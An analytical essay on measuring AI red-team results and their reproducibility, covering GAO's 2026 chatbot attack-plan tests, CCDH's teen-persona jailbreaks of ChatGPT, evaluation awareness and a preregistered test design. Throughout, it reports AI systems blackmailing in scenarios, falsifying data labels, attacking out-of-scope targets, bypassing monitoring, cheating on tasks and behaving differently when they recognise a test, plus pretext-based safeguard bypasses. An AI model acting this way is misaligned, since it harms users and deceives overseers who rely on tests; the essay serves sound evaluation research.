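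Defenders of such experiments usually argue that a contrived scenario can still prove that something is possible. They are right, and for some purposes that is enough. After the study, a company could no longer assume that safety training would stop an e-mail assistant from ever blackmailing its staff, and it had some idea of which combinations of access and information to avoid.

The defence doesn't cover claims about how often blackmail will happen. That rate is the share of real assistants that face such a situation, multiplied by the share of those that resort to blackmail. Anthropic measured only the second number, in a situation it had designed. If one assistant in a million faced such a situation, and 80 per cent of those resorted to blackmail, the overall rate would be 0.8 in a million. Nobody knows the first number, so Anthropic's result is compatible with almost any overall rate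 below 80 per cent.

### A campaign group that published its denominator

Campaigners usually publish alarming examples, but they can also report how often a system fails. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of online platforms, did both in *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through the interface that software developers use, and classified 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses as harmful.

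Because the group published the denominator, readers can see how few prompts there were and that almost half the responses were not harmful, which they could not have learned from the examples alone. The 95 per cent range for the share of harmful responses would be about 50 to 56 per cent if the 20 responses to each prompt were fully independent, and about 40 to 66 per cent if they were always the same, since there would then in effect be only 60 trials. Either way, the failure was common for these prompts.

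The campaigners wrote the prompts to cover dangerous subjects, so the figure does not measure how often teenagers' conversations go wrong. The developers' interface lacks some features of the consumer product, such as an account with a stated age, so the rate for a real 13-year-old could be different. The group did not compare ChatGPT with other chatbots or with a search engine, where a determined teenager might find similar material. These limits are reasons to run further tests, but they are not evidence that the group hid its failed attempts.

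### When "cherry-picked" is a sound objection

Whether the objection is sound depends on what the critic claimed. If the reporter writes that the pharmacy's chatbot "routinely" discloses prescriptions, or that it is worse than a rival chatbot she tried twice, the pharmacy is right to ask about the other 59 conversations. It is also right to object if the messages she left out show that she supplied the name of the drug herself, because her selection then makes it look as if the chatbot failed when it didn't.

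The same objection does not address the problem if she has claimed only that the chatbot can disclose a prescription. Every tester who finds a rare flaw has selected it from many attempts, and the pharmacy's own testers do the same when they look for faults to repair. Likewise, OpenAI's complaint about The New York Times is a fair answer to a claim that ChatGPT regularly reproduces the newspaper's articles, but it does not rebut evidence that the model had memorised some of them. A developer also cannot fairly blame a critic for a small sample if its terms of use discourage a larger one. In its 2024 post, OpenAI described deliberate attempts to make its models regurgitate text as a breach of its terms.

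A developer can often check whether a published failure was a fluke. The pharmacy could rerun the reporter's successful conversation 100 times on the same version of the chatbot. If the chatbot disclosed the prescription once, she was probably lucky. If it did so 70 times, the 59 refusals she received mostly reflect how long it took her to find the right pretext, and anyone who learns that pretext can skip the search.

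## One government test counted in two ways

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as ordinary customers and got four AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to help them plan attacks, taking under 12 hours with each. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and reportedly judged that three fell short of its policy. A critic can therefore say that all four chatbots failed, while OpenAI can say that ChatGPT behaved acceptably 99 per cent of the time. Both can be right, because GAO counted whole campaigns and OpenAI counted single responses.

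### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. After talking to experts, the agency chose two scenarios: an explosives attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and assigned two at random to each scenario. GAO published the results under randomly assigned letters, A to D, so readers can't tell which platform produced which plan.

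The details about the prompts' sources, the time limit and OpenAI's count are second-hand. They come from *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report.

The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities designed to look like ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and got past the safeguards using what GAO's report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

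If GAO had used only the prewritten prompts, it could have reported a clean result on every platform, even with the same platforms, scenarios and investigators.

GAO planned to end each test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. When each campaign counts as one trial, this rule does not inflate the success rate, because a campaign that reached the limit would have counted as unsuccessful.

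GAO checked the results more thoroughly than most red teams do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials, and visited suggested locations. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

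*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the plans also contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. The investigators did not build a device, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan made with the information, though the attack might still fail.

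### Four out of four, and three out of 325

| | GAO's count | OpenAI's count |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | a whole campaign | a single response |
| Platforms | all four | ChatGPT only |
| Standard | feasible information for an attack | OpenAI's current policy |
| Judge | GAO, with outside experts | OpenAI |
| Result | 4 of 4 | 3 of 325 (0.9%) |

OpenAI's count covers only ChatGPT, so the matching result from GAO is one success in one campaign.

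A campaign can succeed even when the failure rate per response is low, because the chance of at least one failure grows with every attempt. If each response had an independent 0.9 per cent chance of failure, 325 responses would include at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. These responses were not really independent, however, because the investigators adapted to what they had just read.

GAO and OpenAI also used different standards of harm. GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help an attacker, while OpenAI compared the responses with its policy. An attacker can assemble a plan from answers that are each acceptable on their own, so some of the information GAO counted may have come from the 322 responses that OpenAI found no fault with. GAO could have been right to count the campaign as a success even if OpenAI had found no faults in any response.

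The percentage also depends on how the investigators spent their time. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described an analysis of more than 300 prompts from the tests by a company he did not name. According to FedScoop, the company said about a third of the results were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third redirected the user towards something less harmful. If ChatGPT's responses divided in the same way, leaving out the benign third would reduce the total to about 217 and raise the failure rate from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent.

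The percentage also falls the longer ChatGPT resists. If the investigators had obtained the same three responses within 30 messages, the rate would have been 10 per cent. The higher rate would have been useful evidence that ChatGPT resisted less, but the attacker would have ended up with the same information. The investigators were to stop once they had enough, so the 0.9 per cent does not show how often ChatGPT would have kept helping after they had found an approach that worked.

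The campaign's result matters more to an attacker, who needs only one plan. OpenAI's count is more useful to its engineers, who can examine the three responses and look for the fault that produced them.

### What four successes allow

If each campaign succeeds with probability p, four independent campaigns all succeed with probability p^4. Setting p^4 to 0.05, the same value used to find the upper limit after a clean result, gives a p of about 0.47. The true success rate could be as low as about 47 per cent at one-sided 95 per cent confidence.

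Four successes are therefore good evidence that campaigns like GAO's succeed fairly often, but they are too few to show whether the method works half the time or almost always. If the true rate were 70 per cent, GAO would have had a 24 per cent chance of succeeding four times out of four.

The four campaigns were not fully comparable, because they involved four products and two scenarios. The limit of 47 per cent still applies to the average of the four success rates, because for any given average, four successes are most likely when all the rates are equal. It does not apply to each product separately, since one could have a rate of only 5 per cent if attacks on the other three always succeeded. Each scenario had two successes in two trials, so its average rate could be as low as 22 per cent.

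The calculation also assumes that success on one platform did not help with the next. If the same investigators worked on several platforms, they may have learned on one what would work on another, in which case the four results would provide less evidence than four independent ones.

Repeating the tests would have narrowed the range. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once. One success in one trial puts a platform's lower limit at 5 per cent, while five successes in five trials would have raised it to 55 per cent.

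GAO could also have run both scenarios on every platform, eight tests in total. Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving a company the scenario they expected its product to fail, but it couldn't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the scenario. Both platforms in the explosives scenario suggested an exact date and time, while in the grid scenario one suggested only a season and the other gave no timing. The platforms may differ in how specific their answers are, or the scenarios may call for different kinds of answers. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the design gives no basis for ranking them.

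The finding that each platform could produce such information still holds, as does Walsh's conclusion that the companies do not fully control their products. Hassan went further and said that a terrorist could log on and get a concrete plan in less than 12 hours. GAO's investigators did roughly that, but they were professionals who had studied published prompts, although they posed as customers who had not. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

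### How much the chatbots helped

GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. This comparison matters for policy because a chatbot that saves an attacker two months is more dangerous than one that saves an afternoon. GAO measured the hours, but its summary describes no test that supports the figure of weeks or months.

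To measure how much the chatbots helped, GAO could have given similar teams of investigators the same scenarios and the same 24 working hours, with a search engine but no chatbot. Even four such teams would have been informative. Suppose all four had failed. If chatbots made no difference, there would be a one in 70 chance that all four successes fell in the chatbot group. If two of the four search teams had succeeded, a result at least as favourable to the chatbots would occur by chance about 21 per cent of the time, so the evidence that chatbots helped would be weak.

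A search engine also has a different kind of safeguard, because it mostly returns pages that other people wrote and leaves the user to judge and combine them. GAO's finding is about that combining. The experts' checks show that the resulting plans were usable, but they don't show that an investigator with a search engine would have produced worse plans in the same time.

GAO withheld its prompts and the detailed plans for safety reasons, and few people would want them published. But without them, outsiders cannot check how much the investigators contributed to the plans, or whether another tester would have judged the conversations the same way. Publishing counts of prompts, refusals and hours for each platform would be much less risky than publishing transcripts. An independent reviewer with access to the conversations could answer the remaining questions, including whether OpenAI was right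 to call the 322 responses acceptable.

Even the companies may not have seen enough to check the result. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings, although ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request. Both can be true if GAO shared the findings with Anthropic without the conversations.

### Whether the safeguards "failed"

News outlets described the tests in different words. In the summary above Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026), guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing plans. In the description accompanying Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026), investigators "could bypass safeguards". CBS News' headline, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, continued "when asked to" and did not mention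 safeguards.

The disagreement began with GAO itself. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, notes that Walsh said the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". The written report says that the safeguards triggered and the investigators then circumvented them. The report also warns that the sample was not statistically significant, which presumably means four tests are too few to generalise from.

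"Failed" is fair if the safeguards were supposed to keep the information from the investigators, but wrong if readers take it to mean that the chatbots never resisted. "When asked to" is more misleading, because every platform resisted and the prewritten prompts did not work.

Some safeguards may also act after a conversation ends. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were deliberate or errors. A suspension can't take back information an attacker has already copied, but it could help prevent an attack if the company also alerts the police. GAO's result of four out of four measures only whether the information got out, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have caught the person who asked for it.

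### What the companies said about newer versions

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can be defeated. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. OpenAI acknowledged that work remains. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

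That is plausible, since more than six months passed between the spring tests and the report's release. Bot Mutiny mentions one specific change, new limits on information about violence and weapons that OpenAI announced on 30 October. But announcing better safeguards doesn't show that they work. The companies could test their claims by letting GAO's investigators spend another 24 working hours on each current version. Replaying the old conversations would take less time but be less informative, because the investigators improvised their way past the safeguards once and would presumably do so again if a newer model refused the same messages.

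## Why red-team findings are hard to repeat

Researchers can check a red-team finding by resending the same prompts, having new testers follow the same procedure, or testing the conclusion with another method. To check GAO's result for ChatGPT, they could resend the investigators' messages, give new investigators 24 working hours, or search real conversations for attack plans.

Sending ChatGPT the same messages again would show whether it reliably produces the plans that the red team obtained. Repeating the test with new investigators would show whether success depended on the skill of the first ones. Searching real conversations would show whether anyone obtains such plans outside a test. Most obstacles prevent one or two of these checks, but not all three.

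### Chance, versions and hidden instructions

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a disclosure on one run and a refusal on the next. This randomness affects every kind of check, but testers can overcome it with more runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Someone who repeated the task 100 times would have an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification, and might wrongly conclude that Apollo had made a mistake. They would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so ten runs would almost certainly be enough to see it in that model.

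More runs don't help if the system has changed, and developers can alter a model or its filters without telling users. Anyone who then repeats the old prompts or procedure is testing a different system. In Astra's card, OpenAI compares the model with the latest versions of earlier models and warns that those models' scores may differ from the ones published at launch. This comparison is useful to a buyer choosing a model today, but a researcher can't use it to check the launch figures. The tests change too. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the test, and added results from updated versions of its alignment tests.

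Once a developer retires a model version, outsiders can no longer prompt it and have only saved records to study. Even investigators working at the company may have to rely on records. METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis that was often unreliable. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues could re-run old attacks on Llama 2 because Meta cannot alter the copies people already have.

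Another obstacle is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who did not know which instructions were in force could therefore expect a rate 30 times too high or too low. Hidden instructions make it hard for any tester to reproduce the original conditions, but they are less of a problem for someone studying the live product, since the instructions are part of it.

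### A failed replication or a repaired flaw

Suppose a reporter uses a pretext to get a pharmacy's chatbot to disclose a prescription, and it works in 12 of 20 conversations in May and 3 of 20 in June. If nothing had changed, a fall at least that large would happen in about one in 250 comparisons, so something probably has changed. If she had tried the pretext only once each month, and it had worked in May and failed in June, she could not tell whether something had changed or the difference was due to chance.

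The May finding could have been correct even if the June version discloses prescriptions clearly less often. The best check is to run the same prompts on the May version. If it still discloses prescriptions, the finding was correct and the supplier has since fixed the flaw, perhaps unintentionally. If it now refuses as often as the June version, the original count was mistaken or depended on something nobody recorded, such as the account's earlier conversations. Without access to the May version, outsiders may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

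Developers sometimes fix a flaw before anyone else can confirm it. During its pilot assessment at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The company was right to act quickly, but the fix meant that nobody could reproduce the bug on the live system afterward.

The repair also needs testing, and replaying the old prompts is a weak test, as it was with GAO's conversations. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a repair that outsiders could not check. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.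 The institute could not properly test that configuration. Blocking every known jailbreak is also easier than withstanding another six hours of expert attack.

Replaying old attacks also tends to make newer models look better. OpenAI built one of its fixed test sets from prompts designed to jailbreak its earlier models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that set are to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's high score more convincing. But only new attacks aimed at Astra can show how it compares with models that faced attacks aimed at them.

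### Several teams, one target

New testers may fail to find a flaw because they have less skill or less access than the first team. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, without being told what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which did not, could only send prompts to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

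The study cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, because the only team that failed also had the least access. Four teams are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With three successes out of four, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 99 per cent. Still, if the team that failed had worked alone and reported finding no hidden objective, readers would have been wrong to conclude that the model had none.

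Teams with equal access will also find different flaws, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the pharmacy's chatbot and another finds ten, six of which are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so they missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way by catching, marking and releasing animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The estimate is too low if some flaws are obvious and both teams find those first. The calculation is possible if the first team withholds its list from the second until both have finished.

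### When a model recognises the test

Testers can repeat a clean result and still be wrong about how a model behaves in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Re-running the prompts or bringing in new testers may then produce the same misleading result. Comparing the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use reveals the problem.

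*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

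These scores depend partly on the method. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in judgements. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so the scores show what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider this unprompted.

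Developers have begun to report how often models show awareness of being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Anthropic also looks for awareness inside the model. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company found that awareness appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three recent models. The piece criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

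The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a tempting way to cheat on a task. Adding one line telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task without a planted temptation. The post describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

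Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but also telling it what the test was for raised its score substantially if the description was right and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. A model may therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other conflicting results, including a study in which adding or removing statements that the model knew it was being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

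A model might also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a test is real. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained Astra's simulated attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation could do real harm. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

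Evaluation awareness can make a test that finds no failures much less informative. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot discloses no prescriptions in 600 test conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on its disclosure rate. If the model recognised half of the conversations as tests and would never disclose a prescription in those, only the other 300 count, and the bound rises to 1 per cent. If it recognised all 600, the result puts no limit on how often it discloses prescriptions to real customers.

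Some testers have drawn the same conclusion about their own results. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model for a similar reason. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic explains that it left out full results from its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets of tests because the model had often stated that it was being tested.

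OpenAI tried to measure how much models' awareness of being tested affected one of its comparisons. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra produced 53 per cent fewer serious misalignment flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but unstated awareness still could.

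### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, and both published their findings on 27 August.

The exercise was mainly a check by another method, because each company used its own tests. OpenAI (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic tested the models with simulated users who made plainly harmful requests, and also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. The results agreed less about o4-mini, which resisted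 most of OpenAI's jailbreaks. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as one of the more cooperative models in Anthropic's tests, and names o3 as the most robust.

The numerical scores were harder to compare because both companies had probably made some tests harder for their own models than for their rival's. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which its human testers had successfully attacked particular OpenAI models. The Claude models scored higher than o3, as one might expect, since the attacks were developed on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite bias because its researchers had tuned them on Claude. IBTimes UK reports blackmail rates in those scenarios of 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini.

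OpenAI also found errors in its automatic judge. The company tested jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the responses, its researchers concluded that most of the apparent gap came from the judge, which often marked a tactful change of subject as a failure. This error, which the scores alone would not have revealed, affected the Claude models more, so finding it weakened a result that favoured OpenAI's own products.

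OpenAI warned that the comparisons were not exact and were not estimates of how often the models misbehave in real-world use. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the results did not cover their newest models.

### Permission to test

Rival companies can agree to relax their safeguards for each other, but an independent researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests may lose their account. One company suspended GAO's investigators after their tests, and developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get round safeguards. These rules block attempts to repeat old tests as well as new ones. They also penalise careful work, because someone who repeats an attack 1,000 times to measure its success rate looks more suspicious than someone who tries it once. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may know exactly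 which prompts worked but be unable to share them with a second team.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the legal protection as a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith work within an agreed scope. Cybersecurity has similar arrangements, and the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations treat research done under their disclosure policies as authorised. Without such protection, testers may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

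Developers may struggle to decide who qualifies for a safe harbour, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and may use similar-looking prompts. They can protect only testers who follow agreed methods and limits, but strict conditions could exclude the unexpected attacks that make outside testing useful. A safe harbour also does not give testers access to retired versions, hidden instructions or unpublished prompts.

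### Working inside the company

Outside evaluators can avoid some of these obstacles by working in a developer's offices, with about the same access as its own risk staff. They can test live systems, read internal records and question employees, then compare the results. In METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, one evaluator found that changing a single setting made the company's internal agents bypass its monitoring. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who could only prompt the model would have had little chance of finding or confirming it.

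*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out several ways for evaluators to work inside an AI company. A developer could invite them when it chooses, but might do so mainly when it expects good results. Scheduled visits reduce this problem but give staff time to prepare, while unannounced visits are harder to organise. The paper recommends a continuous presence, because monitoring and models change so often that findings soon go out of date. It also suggests rotating evaluators to protect their independence. Rotation would also show whether new evaluators reach the same conclusions, though each would need time to learn the company's systems.

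The options for disclosure range from secrecy to a detailed report. A developer could announce only that a review took place, which readers might mistake for a good result. A summary would give the main findings and the limits on access, but not enough evidence for readers to check the findings. The paper's preferred option is a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would disclose the effect of any redactions, as METR already does. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

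In practice, the terms have been less open. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, but not of the fact that a review had happened. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would recreate the file-drawer effect. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company that accepts scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that a less willing rival avoids.

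### Prompts that stay secret

Testers often have good reasons to withhold their prompts. A dangerous prompt that one developer has blocked may still work on other companies' models. Publishing prompts can also make a test less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that models may behave more safely because they learned about tests in training, even if they never mention being tested. A model could then pass a published test without being any safer against new attacks.

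When testers withhold their prompts, others can't re-run them. The testers can still publish the time limit, the access they had and the rule for judging success, so that new testers can follow the same procedure. Researchers can also test the finding with another method.

One compromise is to let a few verifiers use the prompts under controlled conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the example of patent cases, in which reviewers inspect source code on the owner's secured computers, take no copies and have every inspection logged. A verifier could re-run GAO's prompts in a similar way, then publish how many succeeded and on which versions. They could also write variations to test whether a repair had fixed the weakness or only blocked the known wording. For this test, they would need access to the configuration that customers receive, which the UK AI Security Institute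 did not get for its final checks on GPT-5.5.

Readers would still have to trust the verifier, who may depend on the developer for future access. A second verifier could check the first one's work, but then more people would see the prompts.

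## A procedure for reproducible red-teaming

Testers can improvise and still produce a failure rate that others can check, as long as they explore and measure in separate stages. In the exploratory stage, they look for failures in any way they like. In the confirmatory stage, they measure how often one suspected failure happens, using fresh prompts and a plan they wrote beforehand.

During exploration, the pharmacy's testers can follow hunches, borrow known jailbreaks and drop an idea after one try, but they should count their attempts so that readers know how long the search took. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises reviewers to ask how many configurations researchers tested, and to expect any who registered no plan to present their results as exploratory.

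### Why a striking result shrinks on retesting

Suppose the testers try 40 pretexts ten times each, and every pretext has a true success rate of 5 per cent. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one pretext will, by luck, work two or more times in ten. If the testers report that pretext's success rate from the same ten attempts, they will put it at 20 per cent or more, at least four times the true rate. If they try it another 100 times, they should expect about five successes, because the luck that made them pick it does not carry over to new attempts.

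A developer makes the same mistake in the other direction if it tests a chatbot only on the prompts the chatbot was retrained to refuse.

### A plan for one kind of failure

During exploration, the pharmacy's testers notice that the chatbot sometimes gives in to people who claim to be a customer's carer. They want to know whether it does so in fewer than 1 per cent of such conversations, so they write a plan.

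**Threat model.** The attacker has an ordinary account, no technical skill, and the customer's name and date of birth. The testers use a copy of the chatbot with fictional customers, so no real prescriptions can leak. A disclosure counts if the chatbot names a medicine in the customer's record or describes it clearly, as in "her blood thinner". Invented medicines don't count. The testers repeat any conversation in which the chatbot loses its connection to the records.

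A precise rule set in advance can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply that rule consistently, but the results would not measure undesirable behaviour.

The pharmacy needs 299 independent conversations, and it sets the pass mark at no disclosures. A system with a 1 per cent harm rate then has less than a 5 per cent chance of being certified.

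A good chatbot that discloses only once in 1,000 conversations would still fail this test 26 per cent of the time. If the pharmacy allowed one disclosure and ran 473 conversations to keep the same protection, that chatbot would fail only 8 per cent of the time. The pharmacy chooses the smaller test and accepts more false alarms.

The test still needs more than 299 conversations. The judge catches about 90 per cent of disclosures, which raises the number to 332. The testers also plan to use five versions of each script, and they estimate from an earlier test that the correlation between versions is 0.05. That gives a design effect of 1.2 and raises the number to about 400. They draw 80 scripts at random from a pool of 300 written by people who have not seen the exploratory transcripts. The result will apply to the kinds of conversation in that pool.

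The attempt budget for each trial is one conversation of up to ten messages. The tester uses set replies when the chatbot refuses. Every conversation starts in a new session with nothing carried over. A chatbot that passes this test may still fail against a thief who tries 50 times.

**Stopping rule.** The testers run all 400 conversations even if the chatbot fails early, because the engineers will want to know the failure rate. They may not keep rerunning a failed test until it passes. If the pharmacy wants to allow one retest, it can limit the risk of false certification to 2.5 per cent in each round, which requires 368 independent conversations per round instead of 299.

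**Positive control.** The pharmacy alters another copy of the chatbot so that it discloses in about 5 per cent of carer conversations. The testers hold 100 conversations with it, each from a separately written script, and mix them at random with the other 400. The judge should flag four or five of the 100. A working test would produce no flags only about 1 per cent of the time, so if the judge flags none, the pharmacy throws out the whole test and looks for the fault.

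**Judge.** A language model compares each conversation with the fictional customer's record. Before the test, two pharmacists label 200 exploratory transcripts, and the model flags 90 of the 100 that contain disclosures. During the test, the transcripts given to the model and the pharmacists don't identify which copy of the chatbot produced them. A pharmacist checks every flag so that false alarms don't count against the chatbot.

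The testers log every conversation, including refusals, crashes and repeats, with the time, model version, settings and system prompt. If they depart from the plan, they record when and why. The supplier's server records can confirm that no conversations are missing.

**Analysis.** The pharmacy writes its calculations into the plan and tries them on made-up data first. Suppose the judge finds no disclosures in the 400 conversations. The 95 per cent upper limit on the harm rate is 0.75 per cent if the conversations were independent, 0.82 per cent after allowing for similar scripts, and 0.91 per cent after also allowing for the judge's misses. The pharmacy can claim a rate below 1 per cent for this version and this kind of conversation. A single disclosure would have raised even the first limit to about 1.2 per cent.

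If the testers also notice something unexpected, for example that the chatbot nearly gave in whenever a script mentioned a hospital, they should report it as an idea for the next round of exploration. Testing it on these 400 conversations would repeat the mistake of the 40 pretexts.

A second team follows the same plan with new scripts from the pool, and does not see the first team's results until it has finished. If it also finds no disclosures, the combined upper limit falls to about 0.45 per cent. If it finds three, the two teams' results may still be consistent, because all three would fall to the same team about a quarter of the time even if the true rates were equal. But a combined three in 800 gives an upper limit of about 1.1 per cent after allowing for the judge's misses, so the pharmacy would have to withdraw its claim.

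### Proving that the plan came first

The pharmacy may not want to publish its plan before the test, because the supplier could train the chatbot on the scripts. It can publish a hash of the plan instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file with the same string.

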